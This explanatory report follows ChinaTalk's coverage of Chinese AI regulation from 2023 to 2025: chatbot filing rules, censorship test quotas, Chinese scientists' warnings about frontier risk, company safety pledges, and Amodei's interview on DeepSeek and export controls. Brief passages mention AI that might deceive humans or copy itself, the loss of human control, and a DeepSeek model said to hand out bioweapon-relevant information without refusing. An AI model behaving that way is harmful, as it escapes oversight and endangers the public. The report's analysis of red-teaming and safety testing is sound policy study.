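# ChinaTalk on Chinese AI safety debate and governance, 2023 to 2025

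## What ChinaTalk is and what a reader needs to know about Chinese AI policy

ChinaTalk is an English-language newsletter and podcast about Chinese technology and policy and China's rivalry with the United States. Jordan Schneider founded and edits it. Between 2023 and 2025 its writers covered China's new rules for chatbots, the debate among Chinese scientists over the dangers of advanced AI, and the first attempts by Chinese and Western governments to discuss those dangers. In a January 2025 appeal to readers, Schneider estimated that "maybe three people" wrote full time in English on China's AI industry (ChinaTalk, 2025), though he was raising money and had a reason to give a low number. Few others covered these subjects in English, so the best way to check a ChinaTalk claim is often to read the Chinese document it is based on.

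### From ChinaEconTalk to a small think tank

In 2017 Schneider was tired of his job at the hedge fund Bridgewater and applied for every fellowship in Asia he could find. Peking University's Yenching Academy offered him a free master's degree, he recalled in *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*, a 2026 podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations. He spent three years in China and started ChinaTalk from his dormitory under the name ChinaEconTalk. The podcast belonged to SupChina, a news site about China, Schneider wrote in *How Amazon Lost in China*. The newsletter consisted of translations. An early issue promised articles from Chinese media on "tech, business, and political economy", and the author page *Jordan Schneider* at Stanford's DigiChina project describes these as weekly picks from whatever was trending on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and publishing app.

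Schneider moved back to the United States during the pandemic and for a while ran ChinaTalk alongside another job. His first year working on it full time was 2023, when he published 80 episodes and 145 newsletters, according to *ChinaTalk 2023 in Perspective* (Schneider, 2023). He hired his first two full-time employees around the start of 2025, and by 2026 he had about five researchers and was calling ChinaTalk both a think tank and a media outlet.

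Subscriber numbers come from ChinaTalk itself and are not fully consistent. The January 2025 appeal cited 50,000 subscribers. ChinaTalk's *Our Year in Review* (2025) put the December figure at 65,000 after growth of 60 percent, which implies a starting figure closer to 41,000. By the middle of 2026 the count had passed 75,000, according to *The 20 Most Interesting Ideas We've Found in 2026* (2026). The best-known description of the readership comes from ChinaTalk's page for advertisers, where it claims thousands of senior officials and business leaders as readers, and more than two hundred subscribers at the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Financial Times*. According to the same page, half of the podcast's audience lives outside the United States.

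Some of ChinaTalk's funding comes from donors with a stake in AI safety. In January 2025 Schneider thanked the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, among others. The list of past grants on ChinaTalk's site also includes Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder of AI safety work, and Anthropic, an American AI company that competes with Chinese labs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appeared on the podcast in early 2025. Schneider writes that he accepts only unrestricted funding, which should keep donors from ordering particular articles, but they still have an interest in the coverage.

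Staff write part of the newsletter, and outside contributors write much of the rest. Among the staff, Irene Zhang, who covered the first draft of China's chatbot rules in 2023, grew up between Beijing and Vancouver and studied Chinese politics at Stanford. Lily Ottinger, the managing editor, learned Mandarin while teaching in Taiwan. ChinaTalk's call for contributors for early 2026 offered a few hundred dollars a piece and let authors use a pseudonym. Bit Wise and L-Squared are two pseudonyms that recur in the AI coverage. Bit Wise wrote the most detailed essays on how China's rules work in practice, and L-Squared is a tech worker in Beijing. Pseudonyms let people with inside knowledge write when they otherwise could not, but readers cannot look up these contributors' training, employers or interests.

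### Translations, essays and interviews

Translation is the oldest of ChinaTalk's formats and the most reliable for showing what someone in China said in public. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an essay by Bit Wise on a technical standard for chatbots, quotes an April 2024 article from the technology company Alibaba and prints the Chinese beneath the English. Alibaba asked regulators to take "a more open attitude" to training data, so long as companies respected national security, personal information and trade secrets. The quotation shows that a large Chinese company felt free to ask for looser rules and how it framed the request, but not whether the regulator listened or what Alibaba does with its own data.

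The same caution applies even more strongly to ChinaTalk posts that collect Chinese online reactions to an event. The newsletter's *Sitemap* for 2023 lists several, including "Baidu's ERNIE: China Reacts", on the launch of an early Chinese chatbot. These round-ups show what some people posted, but they are weak evidence of what the Chinese public thinks, because censors have removed some posts before anyone can collect them and the writer then selects from the rest.

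Essays make larger claims, and their worth depends on their method. The strongest example is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise's study of China's algorithm registration, the filing that providers of certain AI services must make with the internet regulator. Bit Wise read the official documents and Chinese legal commentary, then interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process. The interviews took place between April and June 2024. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, commented on a draft. The lawyers are unnamed, and they contradicted one another. Some said that provincial offices test models themselves, while others said that those offices only pass papers to Beijing. Bit Wise reports the conflict and speculates, labelling it as such, that practice differs by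 province. The procedures were also changing during the interviews, so the essay is best read as a description of mid-2024.

Many essays also contain forecasts, often in the paragraph after a quotation from the law. Zhang's *China's New AI Regulations* (2023) went through the draft rules article by article and predicted what they might do to Chinese AI companies. Readers could check her quotations against the draft right away but had to wait to see whether her predictions were right.

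An interview is evidence of what the guest thinks. Some guests report research, as Sheehan did when Schneider interviewed him about how companies, academics and the public influence Chinese AI rules. Many others give their own judgment, and well-informed people disagree. As a guest on the CFR podcast, Schneider said his impression was that the Chinese still see AI as a normal technology and don't believe in its more unusual dangers. Two years earlier, Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, had found "mounting evidence" that China shares the concern about extreme risks. Schneider was speaking off the cuff, while Sheehan set out papers, speeches and Party documents that a reader can look up. That is a reason to give Sheehan's account more weight on what Chinese institutions have said, though it doesn't settle what Chinese leaders privately believe.

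### Where the coverage is thin

The podcast has few guests from mainland China. In ChinaTalk's *2021 Year in Review* (2021), Schneider counted only one guest that year who lived there, though he had tried to get more. Most of the Chinese academics he contacted never replied, and a handful agreed but later backed out. He wondered whether interviews in Chinese might make guests more comfortable. His count covers only one year, but the guest lists since then lean heavily towards Washington. Episodes in 2025 featured Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Nicholas Burns, Biden's ambassador in Beijing. When the Commerce Department issued a 132-page rule on chips in November 2026, Schneider invited two former members of Biden's National Security Council staff to discuss it on *ChinaTalk*.

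That rule falls under export controls, the American limits on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which is the subject ChinaTalk covers most eagerly. The phrase "export controls" occurs eight times in the 2025 titles listed in ChinaTalk's *Sitemap*, counting newsletter and podcast versions separately and including two on China's own controls on rare earths. "AI safety" occurs once, in the phrase "AI Safety's Death". Titles are a crude measure, but Schneider's comments also suggest that he gives chips priority. He told CFR that computing power will matter more in the long run than who has the best model, and he put the rest of the world's advantage over China in chips at ten or twelve to one.

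He does worry about Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, mostly because they could take revenue from American labs. They also pose a safety problem, because neither the developer nor a Chinese regulator can recall the copies once the parameters are public.

Some ChinaTalk posts are behind a paywall, and readers without a subscription can miss important material. The free part of Zhang's 2023 essay stops just before the translated reactions of four Chinese lawyers. Those reactions are what ChinaTalk added, since the draft rules are easy to find in English and Zhang points to two full translations.

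### One word for safety and security

Counting titles can also miss relevant pieces, because the Chinese word anquan (安全) means both "safety" and "security". It appears in the Chinese terms for "national security", "cybersecurity" and what Western researchers call AI safety. One of ChinaTalk's most useful pieces on AI safety in China therefore has "Content Security" in its title.

English versions of the standard that Bit Wise explained differ on whether to use "security" or "safety". In May 2024 a Chinese committee issued a draft with the English title "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service", and Bit Wise followed the committee in using "security" throughout. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used "Basic Safety Requirements" instead. In a note to their translation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, they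 explained that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems, which English calls safety, and much less with deliberate abuse or sabotage.

The standard is mostly about stopping chatbots from producing content that the Communist Party objects to. CSET and Bit Wise agree on this, whatever they call the standard. Both titles can mislead English readers, because the first suggests protection against hackers and the second suggests tests for dangerous behaviour by the model.

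The ambiguity matters most for frontier risks, the severe harms that the most capable AI models could cause, such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control. A Chinese text that calls for AI anquan may include these risks, or it may refer only to censorship or cybersecurity. Where the meaning is open, Sheehan writes "safety/security". The newsletter ChinAI did the same in the title of a translated report from a Chinese government think tank, *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

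Context can narrow the meaning of anquan. In July 2024 the Party leadership called for a system to oversee AI anquan. Sheehan noted that the neighbouring clauses concern disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosecurity, and that the document covers AI-generated content in a different section. He concluded that the leaders meant large-scale threats to the public, though he could not tell which ones. Alex Colville, in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), examined the tests that Chinese companies must run on their chatbots. Violations of "core socialist values" top the list of risks in those tests. He concluded that political control comes first and that Western observers were wrong to see a convergence.

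Colville was reading the tests, which bind companies now, while Sheehan was reading the 2024 sentence in which the Party announced a system without describing it. Colville therefore has the better evidence on what regulators enforce, but it is much less useful for judging what the leadership may add later, which was Sheehan's subject.

### The Chinese bodies that recur

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the Party's main internet regulator, leads rulemaking on generative AI, including the Interim Measures of 2023. Companies must file their public chatbots with it. The Ministry of Science and Technology has an expert committee on AI governance, which in September 2021 asked that AI "always" remain under human control. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs handles AI diplomacy, including the talks with the United States in Geneva in 2024.

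Other institutions research frontier risks. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed lab, held a full-day forum on them with Chinese and Western scientists in June 2023. Its counterpart, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is among the country's most prolific publishers of technical safety research, according to Sheehan. Tsinghua University in Beijing employs Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Xue Lan, a policy scholar who chairs the science ministry's expert committee. All three belong to CnAISDA, the network that China presented in February 2025 as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists eight members.

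Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation led by Brian Tse, works on AI safety and governance and often explains Chinese AI policy to foreigners. Tse and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng did so on Carnegie Council's 2024 podcast *The State of AI Safety in China*. In their introduction, the hosts said Chinese work on AI safety is more advanced than outsiders generally appreciate.

This list includes more professors and fewer company executives than an American one would. Sheehan explains that Chinese business leaders are less eager and less free than their American peers to shape public debate, while academics fill the government's advisory bodies and officials consult them on policy. A warning from Yao or Xue can therefore reach officials, though the CAC and the ministries still write the rules.

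## China's generative AI rules of 2023 and what ChinaTalk predicted from them

On 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the CAC published draft rules on generative AI, in 21 articles. A regulation it had signed in November 2022 already covered much of the same ground. That regulation governed "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and was mainly a response to concern about deepfakes. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, points out that ChatGPT appeared five days after the signing, and that officials soon decided they needed another regulation.

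### Zhang's reading of the April draft

Zhang's ChinaTalk essay came out three days after the draft. Article 4 of the *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023) required providers to ensure that generated content would "reflect the Socialist Core Values" and banned content that might subvert state power, harm national unity or upset the social order. Zhang saw little difference between these requirements and ordinary internet censorship.

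The accuracy requirements were harder to meet. Article 4 also required outputs to be "true and accurate", and Article 7 made providers guarantee the truth and objectivity of their training data. Language models produce errors in fluent prose, and developers train them on far more web pages than anyone could check. Zhang noted that ERNIE, the search company Baidu's chatbot, already made things up, and concluded that the technology could not fully comply.

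Article 15 gave providers three months to stop a model from repeating a fault. Zhang called this a grace period that might spare the CAC from closing too many products. The text is slightly stricter, because providers still had to filter the offending content and the three months applied to retraining the model.

Article 17 required providers to describe their training data, and Zhang expected regulators to push companies to reveal much more than they had so far. Baidu, for example, had spoken vaguely of "trillions of web page data". Zhang's quotation of the article omits its opening words, which make the duty depend on what the CAC and other departments require. Officials could have used the article to question companies without making the answers public.

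Article 20 set fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,500 to $15,000), which applied only where no other law set a penalty. Zhang thought the fines were mild but warned that criminal investigations were possible.

Her larger doubt was whether anyone could enforce the draft. She described Chinese censorship as effective overall but "reactive, manual, and sometimes haphazard" in detail, and recalled how it had struggled with footage of the November 2022 protests. A chatbot writes something new for every user, so censors have no single post to delete. She wrote that many Chinese lawyers also seemed unconvinced that the CAC could enforce the rules as drafted. She used the line "Let's just treat it as a beautiful vision for humanity" as her subtitle.

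She also made a forecast. Censorship, she wrote, might "dramatically hinder" Chinese language models and leave the country "a pace behind the West".

### What changed by July

The final text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), took effect on 15 August. Six other agencies also signed it, including the state planning commission and the science ministry.

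| Subject | April draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Article 2: research, development and use of products, and services to the public | Article 2: services to the public in mainland China; exemption for those who develop or use the technology without offering such services |
| Political content | Article 4: outputs must reflect socialist values | Article 4: much the same, with a duty on users as well |
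| Accuracy | Article 4: outputs "true and accurate" | Article 4: "effective measures" to improve accuracy |
| Training data | Article 7: providers ensure truth and objectivity | Article 7: "effective measures" to improve them |
| Security assessment | Article 6: every public service | Article 17: only services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Users' real names | Article 9: compulsory | No such clause |
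| Faulty content | Article 15: filter it, and retrain within three months | Article 14: stop it promptly, retrain with no set deadline, report to the authorities |
| Information on training data | Article 17: as regulators require | Article 19: during inspections, with a duty of secrecy on officials |
| Penalties | Article 20: fines, suspension or termination | Article 21: warnings and suspension; fines only under other laws |

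The limit to public services matters most, because it lets a company train a model or build a tool for its own staff without filing anything. How much of a concession this was depends on how one reads the draft. The English translation seems to cover research and development separately from public services. Sun and Zeng, in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, think this misreads the Chinese and that the draft also applied only where a company served the public. In their view, the July text made an existing limit explicit.

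The final rules dropped a sentence making providers responsible for lawful sources of training data, which the Library of Congress' *China* (2023) lists among the deletions. This concession is smaller than it looks, because Article 7 still requires "data and underlying models from legitimate sources", and regulators soon used that wording.

Most observers still saw the changes as a retreat. That August, the AFP reporter Teng quoted Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School, who thought they might show that Beijing believed it was in an AI race and had to stay competitive.

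### Who had a hand in the changes

In ChinaTalk's *How China Regulates AI* (29 August 2023), Schneider and Sheehan discussed how China makes such rules. The episode was based on Sheehan's paper, which describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. First, an event such as the success of ChatGPT creates a problem. Xi Jinping's priorities and Party ideology then limit the acceptable answers. Within those limits, scholars, journalists and companies argue over proposals, and the bureaucracy turns some of them into law. Ideas move back and forth between the layers. Sheehan found no sign that Xi had managed the AI rules personally. The CAC wrote the drafts, often with experts from other ministries' think tanks, and brought in those ministries as co-signatories at the end.

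Sheehan's best-documented cases come from earlier regulations. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) describes how a 2020 magazine article about delivery riders, whose apps pushed them into danger, set off a public outcry. Within a year, the draft rules on recommendation algorithms included protection for such workers. Technology companies also persuaded regulators to write "deep synthesis" instead of the more alarming "deepfakes".

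The evidence for the 2023 rules is more circumstantial. Seven Chinese scholars had proposed limiting the security assessment to services that could sway public opinion, as Article 17 now does. Baidu, SenseTime and other companies had also commented, and Sun and Zeng write in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* that the companies' input "appear[s]" to have influenced the rules. There is some doubt because public comment closed on 10 May and the CAC approved a text on 23 May, which is little time to consider objections. Officials may have heard the objections privately before then, or the other agencies may have softened the text afterwards.

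### L-squared and Qi on the burden that remained

In *How Tight AI Regs Hurt Chinese Firms*, a dissent ChinaTalk published in late 2023, L-squared argued that the rules reached further than foreign analysts had noticed and that "confused and overbearing" regulation was slowing the spread of AI through the economy.

Part of the case was about the meaning of the word "public". An employee handling algorithm registration for a Beijing company that sells software to businesses said the term could include the staff of client companies. L-squared added that 50 of 151 deep synthesis algorithms registered in June and August 2023 served business customers.

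That count is weaker support than it seems. Companies had registered those algorithms under the deep synthesis rules, which Sun and Zeng note apply regardless of who the customers are, and the June batch came before the Interim Measures existed. L-squared relied on a single employee for the meaning of "public" in the new rules, but his account deserves some weight because he was dealing with the regulators himself.

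Large firms were the biggest group of registrants on the same lists, at 40 percent. L-squared took this as early evidence that registration favoured companies with compliance teams, but called the analysis "shallow". The analysis relied on a commercial database's estimates of company size, ten of them corrected by hand. In *AI in Chains*, Qi cites L-squared as finding that smaller companies and startups made up 44.2 percent, so small firms may have outnumbered large ones. Nobody counted the firms that gave up or never applied.

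The estimate that registration took two to three months came from a single news article, but it was probably about right. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the average time for filing a large model to two months by giving companies individual guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

Qi's essay followed soon afterwards and made three arguments. First, censoring the training data would narrow it and weaken the models. Second, paperwork and staff training would burden providers, especially small ones. Third, users would stay away because they feared accidentally generating something illegal, as Article 14 requires providers to report users who break the law. Some might switch to foreign services, and Chinese companies would then lose revenue and feedback. Qi added that a slowdown was "not inevitable", because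 the measures were only interim and the detailed requirements were still a draft.

### A small firm's chatbot, step by step

A national standards committee issued that draft in October 2023, and it is available in English as CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023). It shows what the burden would have been. For example, a small company that wants a chatbot to answer customers in its online shop would not qualify for the exemption for internal tools, because its customers are members of the public. If customers can post or comment, the service may well count as able to influence opinion.

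The company first needs a model but cannot afford to train one, and the draft barred it from building on any model that had not been filed with the regulator. That ruled out American models, whose developers were unlikely to file. L-squared lists the remaining choices: pay for access to a closed Chinese model, use an open one such as Baichuan-13B unmodified and accept weaker answers, or fine-tune the open model and explain the process to the regulator. To fine-tune it on old customer chats, the company needs users' permission and must check at least 4,000 samples by hand and find 96 percent of them free of 31 listed risks.

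The company must then test the chatbot, even if it only handles refunds. It compiles at least 10,000 banned keywords and 2,000 test questions. It runs three rounds of at least 1,000 questions each, checking the answers by hand, by keyword and with a classifier, and needs a pass rate of 90 percent in each. The chatbot must also refuse 95 percent of a further 300 questions that it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of another 300 that it ought to answer, on subjects that include China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs".

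Senior managers sign the report, and the company then files under two procedures. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Fangda Partners, call this "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026* and explain that the algorithm goes to the central CAC and the generative AI service to its provincial office. Algorithm registration requires details of the training data and a security self-assessment, and the CAC publishes a shortened version. The October draft would have required the company to repeat the assessment and filing after an important update to the model.

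### How the requirements loosened

Qi was right to hedge. The committee issued its final text in February 2024, which CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The final text dropped the repeat filing and required only an in-house assessment after updates. The sizes of the keyword list and the main question bank became recommendations, which a company could miss without affecting its overall result. A company that failed some clauses could report the failures and submit a plan to fix them. Our shop's chatbot no longer had to discuss martyrs, and the committee recommended that its owner add questions on the subject to those it should refuse.

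A service built on another company's model still had to use one that had been filed with regulators. Providers also had to assess whether their chip supply was secure. The committee added a paragraph telling providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or help create biological weapons, but it included no test for these risks.

A national standard replaced this document in November 2025. In CSET's translation, the new standard's main chapters no longer require a filed base model or ban training on information blocked in China, and the size of the question bank has moved to an appendix "for reference". The 90 percent pass rate remains. Practice may have changed less than the text. Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* counts 92 of the capital's 201 registered models as independently developed and 109 as fine-tuned from registered ones, so none is listed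 as built on an unregistered base. Most of these models probably predate the standard, since Beijing's total was only 209 at the end of 2025, according to Zhitong Finance (2025).

The biggest relief for small firms is a lighter procedure for companies that only call a filed model over the internet. They now register with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and display the model's name and number. These registrations are growing faster than full filings. At the end of 2025 there were 435 registrations and 748 full filings, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 there were 955 and 1,245, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

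Regulators have meanwhile added rules for particular uses. GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the CAC and four other departments announced measures for chatbots that imitate human companions. The measures came into force in July. China had still not passed the comprehensive AI law that L-squared and Sheehan were expecting in 2023.

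### Did the rules hold Chinese AI back?

Qi's prediction about users was the least accurate. According to official figures reported in *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users* (Cao, 2026), China had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, up 141.7 percent in a year. Fear of generating something illegal evidently did not deter most people.

L-squared's forecast was about startups and small businesses, for which the evidence is less direct. Some 55,000 generative AI companies were founded in the first half of 2026, 28 percent more than a year earlier, according to MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026*. New companies can fail quickly, and there might have been more of them under lighter rules. Still, the sector would be unlikely to grow this much if regulation were severely holding it back. L-squared was also judging the rules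 of late 2023, and regulators relaxed several of the clauses L-squared had criticized.

Zhang's "pace behind" prediction is harder to judge. China was already behind when she wrote, and in December 2026 its best models still trailed the strongest American ones by some months. But the best open-weight models were Chinese, even though American developers of such models face no Chinese censorship and can buy better chips, so the rules cannot have severely held back Chinese developers. This comparison slightly overstates China's position, because the leading American companies keep their best models closed.

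DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose cheap and capable open-weight models startled American investors in January 2025, is the usual counterexample to the pessimists. In ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, the investor Kevin Xu attributed its success to factors that have little to do with regulation. A hedge fund paid for the lab, which had no need to make money. It had run its own data centre since about 2019, before the American export controls, and it hired young engineers from Chinese universities and let them try out ideas right away. Xu warned against generalizing from such an unusual company.

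The Interim Measures also did not cover DeepSeek's research, because they apply only when a company serves the Chinese public. DeepSeek's success is therefore little evidence about the costs for our online shop. It is better evidence against Qi's first argument, that censored data would produce weak models. DeepSeek worked within the system and even helped draft the 2025 standard.

Chips explain the remaining gap better than the rules do. Xu thought that even $100 billion would be of limited use to DeepSeek while export controls restricted what it could buy, and Schneider's estimate of a tenfold foreign advantage in chips also supports this explanation. In the same interview, though, Schneider said that plenty of chips were lying around in China, some with local governments. No one has measured how much of the gap comes from chips, talent or compliance, and L-squared admitted in 2023 that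 the share due to compliance was unclear.

Zhang's doubts about enforcement have proved more accurate than her forecast. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, regulators dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). That is over six times the number of services and applications that had completed filing or registration by October. Not all of those products needed to file, but the figure suggests that many developers had done what L-squared described in 2023, skipping the paperwork and hoping to stay too small to notice.

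## How Chinese scientists, institutes and labs discuss frontier risks

The Interim Measures dealt mainly with the content chatbots produce for the public. A few months after they took effect, several Chinese academics, including Andrew Yao, signed a statement warning that advanced AI would pose an "existential risk to humanity" in the coming decades. They were attending the international AI summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and signed alongside Western colleagues, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

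The signatories called for an international regulator, compulsory registration and audits of advanced systems, and procedures for shutting a system down immediately. They also wanted developers to spend 30 percent of their research budgets on safety. They feared "uncontrolled frontier AI development" (quoted in Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*), rather than the forbidden content that the CAC looks for.

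Yao was at least as blunt in China as in the English statement for a foreign summit, which suggests the statement was not just a courtesy to the hosts. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he compared AI to a new species many times more powerful than humans and told the audience, "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated."

It is hard to tell how many Chinese scientists agree with him. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* profiles Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, whom the author picked partly because they are among the most vocal on safety. Scientists with no interest in the subject rarely appear in such accounts. People who build products seem less worried. In *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, a ChinaTalk piece, Afra describes Chinese technologists as practical people who constantly talk about artificial general intelligence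 (AGI), AI that matches humans at most intellectual work, without really believing in it.

### What seventeen companies promised

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Zhipu, a Beijing start-up now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese one, although the organisers had approached others.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) of the China AI Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu and DeepSeek, whose Chinese name the English version renders as "DeepQuest". In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) found the wording so similar to that of the Seoul commitments, and sometimes identical, that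 he thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one.

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | Chinese companies, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility within the company | Structures for the safety of frontier systems | Commitment I: a designated leader and specialised teams |
| Limits on risk | Red lines for severe risks, and steps to take if a model reaches them | Commitment I: "realistic safety risk baselines", with no stated consequence for crossing them |
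| Testing | Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) to find severe threats | Commitment II: red-teaming before a release or update, with priority for reasoning and for fields such as healthcare, finance and law |
| Data and infrastructure | Less detailed | Commitments III and IV: encryption, defences against tampering with training data, penetration tests, plans for incidents |
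| Transparency | Capabilities and limitations of models | Commitment V: much the same, through model documents or service agreements |
| Open-weight models | No specific clause | Commitment I: "appropriate safety measures" |
| Research | Research on risks; use of AI on global problems | Commitment VI: much the same, with attention to AI agents and robots |

Singer credits both groups with promising to test for severe threats, but the Chinese text is vaguer. It mentions neither biological weapons nor cyberattacks by users, and it treats "uncontrollable elements" as a subject for research, so a company could keep every promise without testing for a frontier risk. Singer acknowledges that red lines are missing and suggests that they may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it was embracing AI.

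Two more Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed the Seoul commitments in February 2025. That July, Chinese companies renewed their domestic pledge with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek was absent. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by then, and compliance elsewhere was patchy.

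### Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls

In February 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released its R1 model, ChinaTalk published Schneider's interview with Dario Amodei. Asked for a message to DeepSeek, Amodei praised its engineers and urged them to take the dangers of autonomous AI seriously. Anthropic tests whether models will give out information about biological weapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks, and Amodei said DeepSeek's model had done the worst of basically any it had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". He did not think current models were dangerous in this way, but thought they might be later that year or the next.

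Amodei did not specify which DeepSeek model he meant, how many questions Anthropic had asked, what the scores were, or which other models were in the comparison. He also did not say whether Anthropic had used DeepSeek's own service or a downloaded copy. His description conflates whether a model refuses to answer with whether its answers would help anyone build a weapon. "No blocks" concerns only refusal. If true, it reflects badly on DeepSeek's precautions, but it does not show that a novice could have used the information. Amodei also had an interest in the matter, since he runs a competitor.

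Export controls took up more of the interview. Amodei argued that if the United States and China were evenly matched in AI, its economic and military value would give both reason to keep going, and neither would stop over unproven dangers. American companies can avoid such a race among themselves because one law can bind them all, but no such law can bind the two countries. He therefore accepted a common objection to American safety legislation, that China would pull ahead if the United States slowed down.

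Amodei's solution was for the United States to build a lead over China. A country can do this by moving faster, which leaves less time for care, or by holding its rival back, as export controls are meant to do. Amodei thought they could keep a Chinese lab from acquiring a million chips, though he did not expect them to prevent it from acquiring tens of thousands. He estimated that DeepSeek had about 50,000. He wanted to extend the controls to the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that American rules still allowed into China. With a two-year lead, he argued, the United States could spend perhaps six months making its own systems safe and still be ahead. It could then negotiate international rules from a position of strength.

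Amodei admitted that the plan "may be futile". He could imagine a lead of two years at most, and labs would have to protect their models from foreign spies to keep it. He also said that truly compelling evidence of danger might persuade both governments to slow down. He told advocates of a pause that producing that evidence should be their "number one task".

The lead has turned out much shorter than he hoped. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July, CAISI (2026) judged Zhipu's three-week-old GLM-5.2 similar overall to an OpenAI model from the previous December. Six months of safety work would use up most or all of such a lead. The controls may still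 have helped, since the gap might have been smaller without them.

They may also have a drawback that Amodei left out. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, reports that several Chinese contacts blamed weak safety testing on the shortage of chips. These contacts want more chips, so they have a reason to say this. Still, testing does use computing power, and a lab short of it may well cut testing before training.

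Amodei also assumed that China would race. A few weeks later, ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presented a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" over whether it would. The Believer quotes Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, saying "Our destination is AGI". The Skeptic replies that the Chinese term for AGI in official documents can also mean "general-purpose AI", and that policy repeatedly focuses on uses such as healthcare and industrial automation. Chinese investment was also modest by comparison with American investment. Microsoft had put $14 billion into OpenAI, while Alibaba had put $1 billion into Moonshot, one of the best-funded Chinese start-ups.

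The anonymous author sided with the Skeptic on government policy but accepted that some founders were serious about AGI. That undermines the picture of two states racing each other, but it weakens Amodei's argument about incentives less, because American labs will behave in much the same way if they merely believe China is racing. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, ChinaTalk later described another difference: Chinese scientists tend to think human-level AI will need experience of the physical world, and they put less weight on software that rapidly improves itself.

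### How Chinese readers responded

Schneider joked during the interview that Amodei's criticism of authoritarian government would keep the interview from going viral in China. Several WeChat accounts then published full translations, as Yiwen reported in ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek*. One translation that included the passage on authoritarianism disappeared, but others that included it stayed online, as did a complete version on the video site Bilibili.

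Yiwen translated comments from five accounts. One WeChat writer agreed that AI safety was important but warned of people using it "as a shield to enforce technological hegemony". Another accused Amodei of double standards for wanting to deny China chips while inviting its engineers to work in America. A user on Weibo, a microblogging site, was more interested in Amodei's admission that DeepSeek might now be among the big companies that can train leading models.

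An investment blogger concluded that Amodei cared more about containing China than about safety, and that he was shifting responsibility for the risks onto China. This criticism is only partly fair. Amodei did cite Chinese competition as a reason American labs could not slow down, but he favoured export controls because they would reduce the need to speed up.

The five comments show that these arguments were circulating and that a frank interview could reach Chinese readers. It is unclear how common the arguments were, because ChinaTalk did not say how many posts it had looked at or how it chose among them. The missing translation is also hard to interpret, because ChinaTalk did not establish who removed it or why.

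AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) uses a larger sample and reports quite different results. It covers 61 Chinese pieces about four Western essays on advanced AI, one of them by Amodei. About 85 percent took no position on the essay they described. Only 18 percent of those about Amodei's essay mentioned competition between the United States and China, although he had called the Communist Party a threat. One financial outlet translated nearly the whole essay but left out the paragraph about the Party.

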